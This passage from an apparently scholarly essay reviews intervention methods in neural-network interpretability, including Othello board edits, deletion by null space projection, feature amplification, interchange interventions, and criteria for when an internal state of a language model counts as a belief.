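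Nanda and colleagues then edited the network's internal board by adding a fixed set of numbers to the activations at each layer, chosen to flip one square from "yours" to "mine" or the other way round. They left the list of moves in the input unchanged. In Othello, a move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. If three squares in a row are empty, yours and mine, in that order, I can play in the empty one. If the edit changes the third square to "yours", that line no longer makes the move legal, and the network should stop predicting it unless another line makes it legal.

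Yetman reports that the network's predictions changed to fit the edited board. A probe alone might have read a board that played no part in choosing moves. But after the edit, the input implied one board and the activations another, and the predictions followed the activations. This is the same kind of evidence as the stimulation of MT, but it tests more detailed predictions, because the rules of the game determine exactly which moves should become legal or illegal. It also counts against the idea that the network relies only on rules linking moves directly to other moves, since editing the board should not affect those rules.

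The network uses the board less late in the game. Nanda and colleagues found that it often computes its next move at that stage before it has computed the board. This is probably because almost every empty square is a legal move by then, so the board is hardly needed. A test near the end of a game might therefore suggest that the network never uses the board.

The edit leaves open what the edited state is about. Every legal list of moves leads to exactly one arrangement of discs, so the state could be about a disc on the board or about the kind of list that would put it there. Both interpretations predict the same moves.

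### Removing a property

Researchers can also try to delete the information, rather than change what a state indicates, and see whether the network still does its task. Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) developed a method for this called *iterative null space projection*. They train a linear probe, remove from the activations whatever the probe was reading, and repeat this with new probes until linear probes no longer work. Deleting anything might do some harm, so Elazar and colleagues compared this deletion with one of the same size in randomly chosen directions.

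Harding uses an example about verbs to show what can go wrong. When BERT fills the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us", it correctly prefers "waves" to "wave". If it does this by keeping track of which nouns are singular, deleting that information should make the two verbs about equally likely. But the same result could occur if the deletion scrambled BERT's information about the structure of the sentence, leaving it with the information that "man" is singular but not that it is the subject.

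Deleting one property can disrupt another because different properties share the same activations. Suppose the downstream system reads number from a value *x* and sentence structure from the sum *x* + *y*. With *x* = 3 and *y* = 1, the second reading is 4. If we set *x* to 0 to remove number, the second reading also falls, to 1. Harding points out that some overlap is guaranteed when there are more properties than dimensions in the activations. She proposes training probes for the other properties as well, and accepting a deletion only if it leaves their outputs roughly unchanged.

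A deletion can also remove too little. Ravfogel and colleagues showed that a nonlinear probe could still recover a property after their method had prevented linear probes from recovering it. If a network's behavior doesn't change after a deletion, the network may not depend on the property, or it may be using information that the deletion left behind.

A network, like a brain, may have a backup copy of the information. The investigator can test for this by deleting the information from one place, then from the other, then from both, using the same input each time. The same test in Newsome's monkeys would have settled what their recovery left unclear. Yetman notes that backups are common in networks, partly because some training methods encourage them. Because a backup can take over, a deletion that doesn't harm performance on the task is poor evidence that the network wasn't using the deleted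 information. A carefully controlled deletion that does harm performance is still good evidence of use.

Researchers can also amplify a property. Templeton and colleagues (2024) separated the activations of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet into interpretable components, one of which responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they fixed that component at ten times its original value, the model mentioned the bridge when it otherwise would not have and described itself as the bridge. When they amplified a component for brain science, the model named neuroscience instead of physics as the most interesting science. These effects match what the components respond to. But a component may never reach ten times its usual value on its own, so the experiment has the same limitation as electrical stimulation of a brain.

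### Swapping states between two runs

An *interchange intervention* replaces part of a network's state with the corresponding part from another run, to test whether the network follows a particular algorithm. One task that researchers use for this gives the network four items and asks whether the first two match if and only if the last two do:

(x<sub>1</sub> = x<sub>2</sub>) = (x<sub>3</sub> = x<sub>4</sub>)

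An algorithm for judging whether two pairs are alike, in that both match or neither does, might check the left pair, check the right pair, and compare the results. Given A, A, B, C, it finds a match only on the left, so it outputs "no". To test whether a network works the same way, researchers run it on this input and on a second one whose left pair doesn't match. They then take the part of the network thought to record whether the left pair matches, and copy its state from the second run into the first. With the same change, the algorithm would have no match on either side, so it would output "yes". If the network uses the copied state as the algorithm does, its output should change too. Researchers make many such swaps and count how often the network and the algorithm agree.

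Networks often spread information over many units, so there may be no single part to copy. Geiger and colleagues therefore trained a map that expresses the activations in new coordinates. They swapped some of these coordinates between runs and converted the result back into activations. Their maps are linear, which amounts to rotating the space of activations, but the underlying theory does not require linearity.

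Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without the restriction, when the map may be any reversible function, the test can match any algorithm for a task to any network that performs the task. The proof needs fairly mild assumptions, mainly that every layer preserves enough information to identify the exact input and that every possible answer can arise from some state of each layer.

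Under the first assumption, the map can identify which inputs the swapped coordinates came from, so it can in effect compute the algorithm's output. Under the second, there are always activations that make the network produce that same output, and the map can convert the coordinates back into those activations. The map is then carrying out the algorithm itself, much as Block's programmers did the thinking for his machine. Sutter and colleagues call such a perfect match a form of extreme overfitting.

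A proof that such a map exists doesn't mean that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train some. In one task, a language model is given a text in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, and the model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm records the order in which the names appear and uses that to choose between them. The models tested had between 31 million and 410 million weights. With a flexible map, even untrained models with random weights reached 100% agreement with the algorithm. These untrained models can't do the task at all, so the result goes beyond the theorem, which covers only networks that can. An untrained model has not learned to use the order of the names, so its agreement with the algorithm can't be evidence of use.

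Linear maps gave more believable results. The largest model began to manage the task only after about 3,000 steps of training, but a flexible map with eight layers produced nearly perfect agreement at every stage, including before training. Agreement under a linear map rose roughly in step with the model's own performance. Flexible maps did not always succeed, however. On the task with four items, agreement with one candidate algorithm, which started by copying the first item, stayed at about 50% under every kind of map. Further experiments suggested that the flexible maps were too small for that algorithm.

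### How powerful may the map be?

Counting only linear maps would miss information that networks appear to encode nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to trust the linear results but admit that they can't formally justify this. Even their linear maps may have learned part of the task, because they sometimes matched the algorithm more often than the network gave the right answer. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is independent reason to think that the information is linearly encoded. Otherwise, researchers have to weigh how well a map fits against how complicated it is.

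A better restriction would depend on what is supposed to use the information. If the claim is that later layers use a state, the map should be no more powerful than those layers. Harding proposes this for probes, which she treats as stand-ins for the downstream system, so if that system is linear, the probes should be linear too. She leaves open exactly which probes qualify, and many layers together can compute very complicated functions, so this may not restrict the map much. She also suggests measuring an intervention's effects on each later layer in turn, which in effect makes the user a single layer. In the apples and pears example, a next layer that can only add *a* and *b* has no usable information about the fruit, but one that can also multiply them has all of it.

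The map should also work on new material. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, agreement was low. If the map had captured how the network tracks the order of names, it should have worked with new names. An untrained network is a useful control because if a map succeeds on one, the algorithm probably comes from the map rather than the network.

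The experiment can't supply the first of these restrictions, because someone has to decide beforehand which part of the network is the user and what it can compute. This limits what interventions can prove, but the problem is less serious in a network than in a brain. The calculations in every layer of a network are known exactly, while researchers can only guess how one brain area uses another's activity.

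### When would such a state be a belief?

Herrmann and Levinstein ask what more an internal state needs to count as a language model's belief. They look for a state that marks sentences as true or false and helps determine what the model writes. They set four standards, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

*Accuracy* requires the state to be right about most questions on which the model should have true beliefs, since true beliefs are supposed to help explain its success. But a state that seems to track truth may track another property. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained probes that distinguished true from false statements with high accuracy. Their statements, such as "Paris is the capital of France", contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" to a set of common facts, accuracy dropped from over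 80% to between 40% and 60%, even though they had trained the probes on some negated sentences. The probes had apparently picked up a property that correlated with truth only in the original statements.

*Coherence* requires a model's verdicts to be consistent with each other. A model that marks "Paris is in France" as true should mark its negation as false, and rewording a sentence shouldn't change the verdict. Coherence isn't sufficient either, because verdicts that tracked what most Westerners believe could be nearly as coherent as verdicts that tracked what is true.

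*Uniformity* requires the model to encode truth in the same way whether the subject is cities or numbers. Marks and Tegmark (2023) found some evidence that models don't meet this standard, since even positive and negative statements about cities seemed to have different directions for truth in the activations. Herrmann and Levinstein describe the standard as pragmatic. A model that encoded truth differently for every subject might still keep track of the truth, but investigators couldn't read its beliefs on a new subject. Uniformity would therefore be useful to investigators, but its absence seems a poor reason to deny that a model has beliefs, since nobody requires human brains to record all their beliefs in one way.

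*Use* is the standard closest to Harding's. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's imaginary tests, a model has to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to someone who is going out in the rain and wants to stay dry. It recommends the umbrella. The investigator then pushes the model's state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that state as a belief. The test comes closer than coherence to Stich's requirement that beliefs combine with one another, because the recommendation also depends on the rain and on what the person wants.

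Use is harder to test for belief than for grammar. If an investigator changes a noun from singular to plural inside a model, the verb should change to match. But the investigator can't predict the effect of changing a belief without knowing what else guides the model, since true beliefs help both a liar and an honest speaker, who will say different things. Herrmann and Levinstein match their accuracy criterion to Harding's information criterion, and their use criterion to her use criterion. They think they don't need her third criterion, because anything that marks sentences as true or false can obviously mark one wrongly.

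Chalmers explains why knowing which concepts are active in a model is not enough to tell what proposition it represents or what attitude it takes to that proposition. The concepts *kill* and *humans* may both be active in a system that represents "kill humans" and in one that represents "don't kill humans". A system that represents a complete proposition may believe it, have it as a goal or suppose it for the sake of argument. Chalmers calls the attempt to identify such attitudes *propositional interpretability*. He calls its central challenge *thought logging*, which means keeping a running record of a system's most relevant attitudes.

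A theory of content has reason to include both information and use. A probe for "the last ferry has left" might succeed equally well whether a system believed this, wanted it or was only supposing it. To tell these apart, we have to see what the state does. If the system is planning a traveller's journey home, a belief that the ferry has left should make it look for a hotel, whereas a goal that the ferry should leave might make it hurry the passengers aboard. Information is needed too, because a state that made the system look for a hotel regardless of what the ferries did would hardly be about a ferry.

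Chalmers also distinguishes active attitudes, which a network would encode in its activations, from inactive but available ones, which it would encode in its weights. Probes and edits of activations test only the active attitudes. If a probe finds nothing about ferries while a model answers a question about cheese, the model may still have the ferry timetable stored in its weights. To find out whether the model can use the timetable, an investigator has to give it a task that depends on the ferry, then look for the activations through which the stored timetable affects the answer.
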